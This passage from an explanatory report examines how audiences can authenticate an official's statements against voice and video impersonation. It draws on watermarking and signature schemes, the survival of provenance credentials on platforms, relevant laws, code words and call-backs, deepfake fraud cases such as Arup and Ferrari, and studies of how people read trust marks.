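The software calculates a fingerprint for each chunk and hashes it. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value is left, which the speaker signs. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a listener check a single chunk with very little extra data. For a speech of 64 chunks, which lasts just over two minutes, a listener who has one chunk needs only six other hashes to recalculate the signed value. Each chunk contains a watermark that the software reads to locate those hashes.

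The software can check a recording at two levels. At the looser level, it reads the watermark and confirms that the mark leads to a record signed by a known speaker. The strict level also requires the chunk's fingerprint to match the signed one.

On unaltered recordings, 694 of 695 chunks passed both checks, and the software accepted none of 1.5 million samples of other speech. Every chunk still passed the looser check after changes to the sampling rate, and 86% passed after a filter reduced the sound to roughly telephone quality. With moderate background noise, 61% passed, and none passed with heavy noise or echo.

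The strict check failed on every chunk after every kind of processing except mild clipping, which barely changes the sound. Ono intended it to detect any change, so it is of little use for audio that platforms process routinely. The looser check survives more processing because it doesn't confirm that the words are the same. Ono didn't test MP3, AAC or the newer codecs that use neural networks. The system located inserted and deleted passages perfectly, but only because every cut fell exactly between two chunks.

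Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, put an entire digital signature into the sound. Their software slightly alters the timing of some frequencies and the relative loudness of others, and adds spare data for correcting errors. Anyone with the speaker's public key can then check the recording offline, if it was at least 4.1 seconds long when signed.

The researchers tested ten-second clips under eight conditions, including MP3 compression, a lower sampling rate and the loss of the last fifth of the clip. Depending on the condition, 98.3% to 99.8% of 1,905 clips of read speech passed, as did 97.1% to 99.4% of 2,048 clips from 18 sets that included music, meetings and telephone calls. None of more than 540,000 checks with the wrong key succeeded.

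These are impressive results for compression, but they don't show that the words are genuine. The default mode, which produced these figures, signs only a short embedded message, not the surrounding sound, so an impostor could copy the signature from a real announcement into a cloned one. An optional mode also signs a rough description of the sound, and it rejected all of the nearly 400 copied signatures the researchers tried. Detecting a change to a single digit in a batch number would be a harder test than detecting a signature moved to a different recording.

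More clips failed after noise removal, with 83% passing after one program and only 62% after another. The researchers simulated the processing that platforms apply and did not upload clips to real ones. They also excluded clips played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

Another difficulty is that the method uses Ed25519, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a type Valsorda suspects is weak. The shortest signature in ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard, is about 38 times as long. Storing it at the rate of the system's slower part would take about a minute of audio, even without error correction. A short clip may therefore have room only for a pointer to a signature stored elsewhere.

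For photographs, Perazzo and colleagues divide a picture into small squares and sign each one together with its position. Anyone can combine many of these signatures into a single short one. A newspaper that crops the picture combines the signatures of the remaining squares, without a secret key, and a reader's browser checks the result. Each picture gets its own temporary key, so a forger can't swap in squares from another picture.

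The signature survives any crop that follows the edges of the squares, but resizing or further compression breaks it. The researchers measured only the size of the signed files. Their prototype offers about 80 bits of security, below the 112 bits that NIST requires. Designing a scheme that efficiently allows both cropping and compression remains an open problem. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a published picture came from a signed original through permitted edits, without revealing the original. They allow more kinds of editing, but Perazzo and colleagues consider them too slow and bulky for this use.

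A permitted crop can also mislead people. If the agency signed a photograph of two packets, one contaminated and one safe, someone could crop it to show only one packet and keep a valid signature. The signature covers the picture's original dimensions, so a browser could at least show the reader how much is missing.

### Where credentials disappear

More products can now create Content Credentials. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that supported them, and Google's Pixel 10 phones now sign pictures too. C2PA began a conformance programme for products in late 2025, although Golaszewski and colleagues say it relies largely on what companies report about themselves. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. But a manifest reaches the audience only if every system that handles the file preserves it.

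Schellmann and colleagues describe how difficult this was for one unnamed news organisation. The software it used to import photographs removed their manifests until the organisation persuaded the supplier to fix it. When the archive moved to a new cloud system, staff feared that manifests were disappearing there too, but they turned out to be intact. As of July 2026, the newsroom could keep manifests for its own use, but its publishing software didn't support them, so readers saw the pictures without manifests and still had to take the organisation's word for where the pictures came from.

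The newsroom also had reasons to hesitate before publishing everything in a manifest. The location could expose a reporter or an anonymous source, and an authoritarian government might use the camera's details to track someone. News organisations sometimes send photographers into hostile places with cameras that don't create credentials, and many buy pictures from freelancers whose cameras don't create them either. Their websites would therefore show credentials on only some genuine pictures.

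The medicines agency has an easier job, because it makes and publishes its own videos and the speaker wants to be identified. But it can't do much about social media.

Two tests in 2026 examined how well platforms use the signals they receive. In March, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on more than 200 AI-generated pictures and videos posted to five platforms. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten AI tools and uploaded each one to whichever of four platforms accepted its format (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The table shows how many of these files the platforms labelled as AI-made.

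| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | about 33% | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 |
| X | – | 7 of 17 |

Platforms may have improved, but the second test was small and used a different mix of tools, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Some failures occurred because platforms read different signals. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's AI tool used an older metadata field, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't recognise. In September, TikTok also missed both files from OpenAI's tools, even though they contained C2PA metadata, which TikTok says it reads.

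Neither test used a signed recording of a real speaker, so neither shows whether a platform would display the medicines agency's name. A platform could read the AI field correctly and still ignore the signer's identity.

In a part of the September test more relevant to the agency, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the posts where they could and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still detect. The agency's manifest would probably be removed too, so a watermark that leads back to it looks like the better option. TikTok consistently added new credentials to files it had labelled, which suggests that removing credentials is a choice, not a technical necessity.

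### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had four more months, which ended this week. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this visibly, unless acting in a purely personal capacity.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, public health and other public interests. It lists prominent labels on deceptive generated or manipulated media as one possible measure, but doesn't directly require them. Neither law requires platforms to keep or display the agency's signature on a genuine video.

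California comes closer with a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act. The amendment moved the start of AI companies' duties to August 2026. It also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to let users inspect certain provenance data and not to knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer to embed such data in what people record. But these duties mainly concern data about the device or system that made a recording, so a platform could apparently comply without telling patients that the video came from the medicines agency.

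## How can people authenticate each other without cryptography?

Suppose a pharmacist gets a call from someone who sounds like the head of the agency and says the recall was a mistake. The pharmacist can hang up and call the agency. People who know each other, or at least know how to reach each other, can use several checks like this. None needs special software, but nearly all depend on something the two sides knew or arranged beforehand.

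### What the impostor must get hold of

Calling back works because the person who received the call chooses which number to dial. An impostor with a perfect clone of the head's voice must also be the one who answers that second call. The impostor could hijack the agency's number, as the SEC's attackers did, but it is easier to put a false number in an e-mail signature or on a fake website and hope the pharmacist dials it. The number therefore has to come from a source the impostor couldn't have written, such as last year's staff directory.

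Two people can authenticate each other with a code word they agreed on in advance. An impostor then has to learn the word, perhaps by hacking a phone on which somebody wrote it down. Anyone who overhears them use the word can also repeat it on the next call.

Asking a question that only the real person could answer takes less preparation. But people post the names of their schools, pets and children online, so an impostor can look up the answers to many traditional security questions.

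An impostor can also get past code words and questions by relaying them. While the pharmacist waits for an answer, an accomplice calls the real head in the pharmacist's cloned voice and asks the same question. The head recognizes the voice and answers, and the impostor repeats the answer to the pharmacist. This requires two convincing voice clones, fast coordination and a head who picks up the phone, so it is probably rare. Calling the head back defeats the attack, because the pharmacist then speaks to the head directly.

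People can also confirm a request through a second channel, for example by texting someone who has just phoned. An impostor must then control both channels. This is easy if one stolen phone receives the calls, texts and e-mail, and easier still if the impostor opened both channels.

Meeting in person is the hardest check to fake, provided the two people already know each other's faces. Strangers have to rely on documents. For example, the staff who handed over the SEC's SIM card met the impostor in person but believed his forged identity card.

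### A pet's name against two random words

Suppose the pharmacist asks for the name of the head's first pet. With invented figures, say an impostor can find the answer online for 40% of targets and, for the rest, guesses a common name and is right 5% of the time. The impostor's chance of passing is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 43%.

Now suppose the two have agreed on a phrase of two words, each picked at random from a list of 7,776, the number of possible results from rolling five dice. That gives 7,776<sup>2</sup>, or about 60 million, equally likely phrases. Knowing about the head's life doesn't help someone guess the phrase, so a single guess has about a 1 in 60 million chance of being right.

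If each call costs the impostor $1 and there is no penalty, guessing the pet's name is profitable when being believed is worth more than $2.33. For guessing the phrase, the threshold is about $60 million.

This advantage disappears if they keep using the same phrase. If each use carries a 2% risk that an impostor learns it, the chance that one knows it after 28 uses is 1 − 0.98<sup>28</sup>, which is also 43%. They should agree on several phrases at a time and cross off each one after using it, though a written list could be stolen. A fresh phrase doesn't prevent relaying either.

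### Arup, Ferrari and Rubio

In January 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an e-mail about confidential transactions from someone posing as its UK-based chief financial officer. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside early suspicions after joining a video call with what seemed to be the finance chief and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about $26 million) in 15 transfers. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the police said the scammers had used video and audio of the real people from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

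The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, adds that police believed the meeting was pre-recorded. The impostor gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. An unexpected question to anyone on the screen might well have exposed the fraud. The Standard reports that the impostors also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, e-mail and one-to-one video calls, but messages through several channels are no better evidence of identity than messages through one if the same people control them all.

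The employee didn't check with head office before making the first transfer, and discovered the fraud by doing so afterwards. About a week passed between the first contact and the company's investigation. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says that the attackers compromised none of the company's systems. Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing, but it suggests that companies shouldn't assume the next fake will be recorded.

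The police advice in the government's reply includes asking callers to turn their heads and watching for glitches. A later list of police tips from IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, also recommends a pre-agreed code word. The code word is likely to stay useful longer, because an impostor whose software no longer produces glitches would still need to know the word.

A Ferrari executive exposed an impersonator by asking a question to check the caller's identity, which nobody did at Arup. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition. In the phone call that followed, the caller had Vigna's southern Italian accent and said he was using a new number because the matter was confidential. The executive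 noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. If it is right, the question worked because the answer was recent and private, and because the executive came up with the question during the call, so the impostor couldn't prepare. It could have failed if the recommendation had been in a mailbox the impostor was reading.

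The impersonation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June 2025 relied partly on voicemail, so recipients could not question the caller. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The display name looked like an official address, but Signal users can choose any display name. A Signal message from Rubio would not have seemed strange either, because three months earlier he had been in a Signal group where senior officials discussed plans for military strikes.

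*State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The public accounts don't explain how the recipients saw through them. But Rubio said that within days of his taking office, foreign ministers were calling the State Department to ask whether he had just texted them, apparently in response to earlier attempts (Psaledakis, *Rubio says he generally uses official channels to avoid impersonators*). To defeat that check, an impostor would have had to intercept calls to the department.

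Rubio also said that he generally talks to his counterparts through official channels to avoid this problem. This protects them only if they distrust messages that arrive any other way, which is hard to insist on when officials sometimes use the same apps as the impostors.

### A false lawyer to vouch for a false boss

In November 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men over a scheme that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. No court has tested the allegations. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026), an employee would hear from someone posing as a chief executive who needed help with a confidential deal, and would then have a call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice or image. The false executive would send the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at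 a large international firm.

To the employee, the lawyer must have looked like independent confirmation. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* explains that the group generally borrowed the names of real lawyers, so anyone who searched for a name would probably find a real person at a real firm. Calling that firm's main number would have been a much better test than calling the number in the e-mail. A handwritten script for the lawyer's part also included a reply for employees who asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement: the boss had expected the question, and nobody else had signed yet. An employee who believed this would have felt unable to ask a colleague.

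Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that an employee at a New York investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer, but the operations department stopped it. Brinsa notes that the indictment doesn't include the department's reason for stepping in. The firm kept its money because fooling the employee who could approve the payment wasn't enough. A bank in Rhode Island lost nearly $2.7 million to the same scheme.

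The impostors in all three corporate cases asked for secrecy, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises treating secrecy and urgency as warning signs. Secrecy helps an impostor because it makes employees feel that calling back to check would be disobedient. A company can fix this by telling its staff that they may always call a known number to check a request, however confidential the deal, and that they won't get into trouble for delaying a genuine one.

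Such a rule seems worth the inconvenience. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of corporate security chiefs had seen attempts to manipulate staff by phone in the past year, and 36% by video call. Despite the headline, these figures appear to cover any manipulation by phone or video, so they don't show how many callers used cloned voices.

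### From two acquaintances to a public

The medicines agency can't rely on a code word shared with a million patients, because an impostor could enrol as a patient and learn it. Having patients call back to check would take too long. If only 1% of them rang the agency and each call lasted five minutes, 20 staff would need almost 42 hours to answer them all. A few people therefore have to check on behalf of everyone else.

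An agency can make a warning harder to fake by releasing it through several independent outlets at the same time. It might send the warning to three broadcasters, each of which confirms it by calling the press office on a number it has used for years. Suppose an impostor has a 10% chance of fooling any one newsroom. The chance of fooling all three is 0.1% if they check separately, but 10% if two of them copy the third. It could be much higher if the impostor has taken over the press office's e-mail and none of the newsrooms phones the press office.

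Patients also have to go to the outlets themselves, since a forger can clone a newsreader as easily as an official, and be willing to wait for a second outlet before acting. Waiting is reasonable for an all-clear, because a patient who goes back to the tablets an hour late loses little. It is less reasonable for the original warning, which may be true even if only one outlet has reported it, since real news often appears in one place first.

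The head can also announce the recall in a room full of reporters. An impostor would then need a double who could fool people at close range and answer their questions, or would have to forge reports from several organisations that can deny them. On 10 July 2025, Rubio discussed his impersonators in Kuala Lumpur. That day, the State Department published its own video of him meeting the press there, *Secretary Rubio meets with the press in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia* (Churms, 2025), and a photographer for the news agency AFP took a picture of a media briefing in the city, *MALAYSIA-US-ASEAN-DIPLOMACY* (Ngan, 2025). Reuters reported what he told journalists. Anyone who doubted that Rubio had spoken to reporters could compare records from these three organisations.

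Readers can easily overcount such witnesses. The credit on the AFP picture includes the word "pool", which means one photographer was working for several news organisations. A pool picture might appear on 50 websites and still be the work of one witness.

A live stream without witnesses is much weaker evidence than a press conference, because software can now change a face and voice as the person speaks, and viewers can't ask questions. But press conferences take time to organise, so an agency with an urgent warning might issue it at once through its usual channels and have its head repeat it in front of reporters later that day.

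### Staking something on a statement

A speaker can also arrange to lose something if a statement turns out to be false. Officials risk their reputations, companies can put up money, and people who make claims to investors risk prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice, for instance, charged Ilit Raz, the founder of Joonko, with misleading investors about the company's customers and revenue. Investors who had received the allegedly false statements contributed about $10 million in 2021 and $17 million in 2022.

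Such a stake raises *L*, the penalty in the honest-signal condition, but only for the person who would have to pay it. Suppose the tablets' manufacturer says they are safe, and its chief executive promises to pay $1 million if they aren't. If a lie has a 50% chance of being discovered, lying has an expected cost of $500,000, which is a good reason to believe the chief executive.

An impostor can read out the same promise in the chief executive's voice. The impostor's expected penalty hardly changes, because nobody knows whom to collect the million from. But the promise makes more listeners believe the message, which raises *G*, the impostor's reward. The Ferrari impostor used legal language similarly, telling the executive to expect a confidentiality agreement and claiming that Italy's market regulator already knew about the deal.

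A deposit is harder to copy than a promise. If the chief executive deposits the million at a bank that will confirm it to anyone who asks, an impostor has to deposit a million too, deceive the bank, or hope that nobody asks. Listeners still have to find the bank's number themselves and call it, or rely on a newsroom that has done so.

Large stakes can also discourage honest speakers. If the head of the medicines agency had to pay personally for a mistaken recall, they might wait for a second laboratory test while patients kept taking contaminated tablets.

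## Do audiences notice and rightly use marks of authenticity?

A signature on the tablet warning helps patients only if someone checks it and acts on the result. Usually a phone or computer does the checking and shows the user a mark, such as a tick, a name or an icon. Web browsers have shown marks like these for decades, so there is good evidence about how people use them.

### A company's name in the address bar

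An ordinary website certificate shows that its holder controls a domain name. In 2007, certificate authorities introduced Extended Validation (EV) certificates, which they issue only after checking that the applicant is a genuine legal entity (The Register, *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome*, 2019). Browsers showed that entity's legal name next to the web address. Someone who copied a bank's website perfectly wasn't supposed to be able to get the bank's name there, but this protected only customers who noticed that the name was missing.

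In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google tested whether customers would notice. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the name from 1% of Chrome users and left it visible for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have been more cautious. But both groups submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 visits to sites with EV certificates. People let the browser fill in their saved card details 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it. They also left or reloaded pages equally often.

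The only clear difference was that people who could see the name opened the panel of site information behind it more often, on 0.25% of page loads instead of 0.02%. Most did nothing once it was open, so some may have clicked by accident. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the 20 most visited EV sites had significantly fewer visits without the name.

All these websites were genuine, so the experiment tested how people react to a missing name when nothing else looks wrong. The name might still have helped someone who was already suspicious of a strange address. But in a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people a PayPal or HSBC login page, and some of the pages had the wrong country next to the company's name. The wrong country did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% in any group mentioned it. One participant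 wrote that they had never noticed "MX" (Mexico) on a PayPal page before, "but it seems legit".

Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it to a secondary panel in 2019. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, said that the name did not protect users as intended and could be confusing. For example, the budgeting site mint.com displayed the name of its owner, Intuit. *Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019) also reported Mozilla's concern that someone could register a company under an existing company's name in another jurisdiction and get a certificate with that name.

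Certificate sellers objected. Sectigo's *Root Causes 32* (2019) cites university research which found that sites with EV certificates were much less likely to phish or spread malware. Sectigo had a commercial interest in keeping the name visible, but its point is compatible with Google's results, because the certificate could be good evidence about a site even though visitors ignored it.

### Marks that people miss

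The results for web addresses are more worrying for the medicines agency, because signed e-mail, website certificates and Bluesky's account names all rely on domain names. Thompson and colleagues showed more than 1,000 people a Google login page whose address began with "accounts.google.com" but belonged to tinyurl.com. They tried several ways of making the real domain stand out, and none significantly improved people's judgement. Telling patients the agency's domain name therefore won't help much if they don't look at the address.

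People can also miss a plain caption. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI-generated picture. Some were shown a caption naming the picture's source, and others were not. When asked later whether the picture was AI-generated, only 51.6% of those shown the caption "AI-generated image" said yes, compared with 45.8% of those shown the same picture without a caption. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they probably hadn't just skipped the article, though some may have seen the caption and forgotten it.

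An impostor can still profit when most people notice a mark of authenticity, because cloning a voice costs so little that deceiving the few who don't notice it may be enough.

### "Authentic" read as "true"

Some people notice a mark but think it means more than it does. The padlock in a browser's address bar meant only that the connection was secure. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users, and 89% misunderstood the padlock. Many thought it meant the website itself was secure, or that it was safe to enter data there. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging an unfamiliar shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

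Criminals can also get the padlock icon that browsers show for HTTPS sites. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports that most phishing sites had one by 2023, when Google decided to replace it with a neutral settings icon.

Content Credentials could cause the same confusion, since they don't show whether the story accompanying a picture is true. Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional material and public statements have sometimes overstated what the technology does.

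The largest experiment on these credentials is *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 6,114 people in the United States, the UK and Norway previews of six news articles, with either no credentials or one of three versions of them. The simplest version was a small logo, and the fullest described the picture, how the publisher had verified it and any edits. Credentials made people rate the pictures as more credible and trust the news source more.

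Trattner and colleagues tested labels rather than signatures, so a pasted copy of the label would probably have persuaded participants just as well. They used mock-ups, filled in some missing details themselves and put standard placeholder text in the section on edits. They also left out AI-generated pictures, so the experiment can't show whether credentials help people tell real pictures from fakes.

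The BBC's tests found smaller effects. The BBC post *Does provenance build trust?* reports that showing where a picture came from had a mainly neutral effect on trust, although it increased trust among people who don't use the BBC. It also reports that 83% of people in a trial of 1,200 said credentials made them trust the media more. But those people had chosen to take part, and asking people whether a label changed their minds gives weaker evidence than comparing people who saw it with people who didn't.

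People sometimes keep the two questions separate. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) showed 15 people posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with varying amounts of detail about how the creators had used AI. Viewers who approved of a creator's openness did not necessarily trust what the picture showed. The study was small, but these viewers had much more information than a tick provides.

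### Trusting whatever has no label

Labels on some items also change how people see the rest. Warnings on some false stories can make the others seem more believable, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for a similar effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of those six pictures, and a third group saw no labels. Labels reduced belief in the pictures that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in unlabelled pictures by about a fifth as much.

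Some increase was reasonable, because half of all the pictures were real, but once the researchers had labelled three fakes, six of the remaining nine (67%) were real. A missing label is some evidence that a picture is real, but the strength of that evidence depends on the share of fakes that get labels. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an audit in which platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. If half of all pictures were fake and platforms labelled a third of the fakes, an unlabelled picture would still have a 40% chance of being fake.

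Treating a missing AI label as evidence that the accompanying claim is true is a clearer mistake. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) first discussed AI labels with 18 people in five focus groups. Participants considered the labels useful but worried that platforms would apply them wrongly or selectively. The researchers then asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts. The posts paired both true and false claims with both photographs and AI-generated pictures.

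Labels helped participants reject slightly more of the false claims illustrated by AI pictures (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score on a standard measure, where zero means guessing, fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Three-quarters of those who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

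Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with headlines found no such effect on unlabelled items. If the effect is real for pictures, it would help someone who reposts the agency head's three-year-old remarks as new. That video is genuine and needs no AI label, so patients used to seeing labels on fakes may trust it more than they otherwise would.

### Honest speakers without a mark

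Honest speakers may lack a mark through no fault of their own. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) describes how 595 people in the United States and the UK rated pictures and videos in a mock social media feed, then rated them again with provenance information added. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, some items had an "incomplete" history, perhaps because an editing program didn't support the provenance standard. People generally trusted these items less and considered them less accurate, which sometimes moved their judgements further from the truth.

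Removing a familiar mark can have a similar effect. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 74% of people said they would probably continue with an order from a legitimate shop when its page had a padlock, compared with 50% when it had no icon. Among people shown no icon, 17% of those who mentioned its absence would continue, compared with 61% of the others.

This seems to contradict Google's field experiment, where hiding the company name made almost no difference. But the padlock was much more familiar, and the survey asked people to think about security, which they rarely do when shopping. Perhaps few people notice a missing mark in everyday life, but those who do may react strongly. If the agency usually signs its videos and then issues an urgent one unsigned, its most careful followers may be the ones who ignore it.

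Many people are already suspicious of genuine pictures. In the experiment by Adena and colleagues, 47.2% of readers who saw the real photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated. Adding the news agency's credit reduced that share only to 42.9%.

Such suspicion may drive readers away from publishers. The researchers offered everyone a newsletter from the article's publisher, and between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group accepted, with no significant differences between groups. But among people who were wrong about the picture's origin, demand was about 10 percentage points higher when they mistook an AI picture for a photograph than when they mistook a photograph for an AI picture. Among people who were right, demand was lower with the AI picture than with the photograph, by a similar amount.

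People who believed they had seen a real picture were more likely to want the newsletter, whether they had seen the photograph or the AI picture. Among people with the same belief, the picture's actual origin made no systematic difference. The greater interest among people who mistook the AI picture for a real one is therefore not evidence that AI pictures themselves attract readers.

The belief might not have caused the difference either, since people who already disliked the publisher may have been quicker to call its picture fake. Adena and colleagues therefore used the random assignment of pictures and captions to estimate the belief's effect. They found that believing a picture was AI-generated lowered people's opinion of the publisher, but their estimate for newsletter demand was too uncertain to establish an effect.

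### Software that checks for the listener

Given how people use these marks, it makes sense for software to check authenticity and interrupt people only when something is wrong. Thompson and colleagues recommend this approach, citing earlier research on full-page warnings. Mozilla's developers described a trend towards treating security as normal and drawing attention to its absence. When a website's certificate doesn't match its address, the browser blocks the page with a warning. Mail services can refuse a message with a forged address before anyone reads it. These checks give patients who have never heard of certificates or DMARC the same protection as experts.

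These checks work because the software has something to check against. A browser has the address the user is visiting, and a mail service can look up the policy of the domain in the "From" line. But a video in a group chat may not come with a reliable statement of whose signature it should have. *Media Integrity and Authentication* calls checking detected provenance against expected provenance an important open question.

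An app could try to recognise the agency's head in videos and warn users when a video is unsigned. But many unsigned clips would be harmless excerpts from news programmes. If 10,000 unsigned clips circulated in a week and 20 were forgeries, 99.8% of the warnings would be false alarms, and users would soon learn to dismiss them.

Software for a narrower purpose could be much stricter. A pharmacy's stock system could accept recall notices only if they carried the agency's signature, and block sales of the recalled batch when a signed notice arrived. A newsroom could hold any announcement supposedly from the agency until its software had checked the signature.

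Software can also use evidence that people overlook, such as the lower rate of crime on sites with EV certificates. But different programs need to reach the same answer, or one patient's phone might approve a video that another's rejects. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that any two programs using the same version of the C2PA standard and the same trust lists should agree on whether a claim is valid, and they criticise the standard for not making this a security goal. *Media Integrity and Authentication* also calls for tools that distinguish strong evidence of provenance from weak evidence.

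### When an assistant passes the message on

Some people now get their news from AI assistants, which may read and summarise the agency's warning. BBC's *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* cites a survey in which 7% of people who get news online, and 15% of those under 25, used assistants for it. An assistant may combine material from established news outlets, smaller publishers and individuals in one answer. If it finds both the agency's warning and an impostor's all-clear, its answer has to favour one or present the disagreement.

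The same report cites research by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in which 45% of leading assistants' answers about news had at least one significant error. Those tests date from 2025, so the rate may have changed, and they measured the quality of answers, not whether an assistant had checked a signature. An assistant that opens the agency's website over a secure connection has some evidence of where the text came from, because the connection authenticates the domain. It has much less if it reads a copy on another site. The user can't tell from an ordinary summary which one the assistant read.

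Users may nevertheless give an assistant's judgement a lot of weight. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, a second saw political bias labels from Ground News, a third saw those labels reversed, and a fourth saw no assessment. People's ratings closely followed ChatGPT's verdicts, which accounted for roughly a third of the variation in perceived accuracy, based on the published statistics. Some of this was probably due to the headlines themselves, since those that ChatGPT called inaccurate may have looked less plausible anyway.

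Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised average accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did, and even the reversed labels raised them. ChatGPT affected willingness to share more than the labels did, and its influence varied less with people's politics. An assistant that wrongly called the agency's warning fake could therefore mislead patients across the political spectrum.

Even an accurate summary loses the agency's signature, because the signature is valid only for the exact words of the notice. The assistant's provider could sign the summary, but this would prove only that the assistant produced it. The agency never said that the assistant "speaks for" it, in the sense used by Lampson and colleagues.

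The assistant could instead quote the notice word for word and attach the agency's signature, so the patient's phone could check the quotation without relying on the assistant. The signature would have to cover the whole notice, and the phone would have to show all of it. Otherwise an assistant could quote "patients should keep taking their tablets" and omit the rest of the sentence, which excluded the contaminated batch.

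## What happens to denials, leaks and unsigned recordings?

Patients can use the agency's signature to confirm that a quotation is genuine, but many statements in the agency's name will reach them without one. Unless the agency signs everything it says, an unsigned statement could still be genuine.

### What a missing signature means

Suppose the agency makes 200 announcements in a year, and impostors make another 20 in its name. The impostors don't have the key, so all 20 forgeries are unsigned. If the agency signs 99% of its announcements, only two of the 22 unsigned announcements are genuine, so a patient who sees one has a 9% chance of seeing a genuine one. If the agency signs 50%, 100 of the 120 unsigned announcements are genuine, and the chance is 83%.

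A forgery is 100 times as likely as a genuine announcement to be unsigned in the first case, but only twice as likely in the second. Most of the improvement comes from signing the last few percent of announcements. An agency that signs 90% leaves 20 genuine announcements unsigned, as many as there are forgeries, so a patient who sees an unsigned announcement has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether it is genuine.

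The chance depends on the share of genuine announcements that still have a signature when patients see them. If the agency signs 99% but messaging apps strip half the signatures, 101 genuine announcements arrive unsigned, and the chance is back to 83%. Patients who check the agency's signed archive avoid this problem.

These figures also assume that the agency leaves announcements unsigned by accident, for instance because a server failed. But a speaker who may want to deny a statement later can leave it unsigned on purpose. If the agency's head signs every recall notice but never signs promises to manufacturers, the record on recalls is no evidence of whether the head made a particular promise. The agency can credibly argue "We didn't sign it, so it isn't ours" only about the kinds of statement it has publicly committed to signing.

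### When silence gives a speaker away

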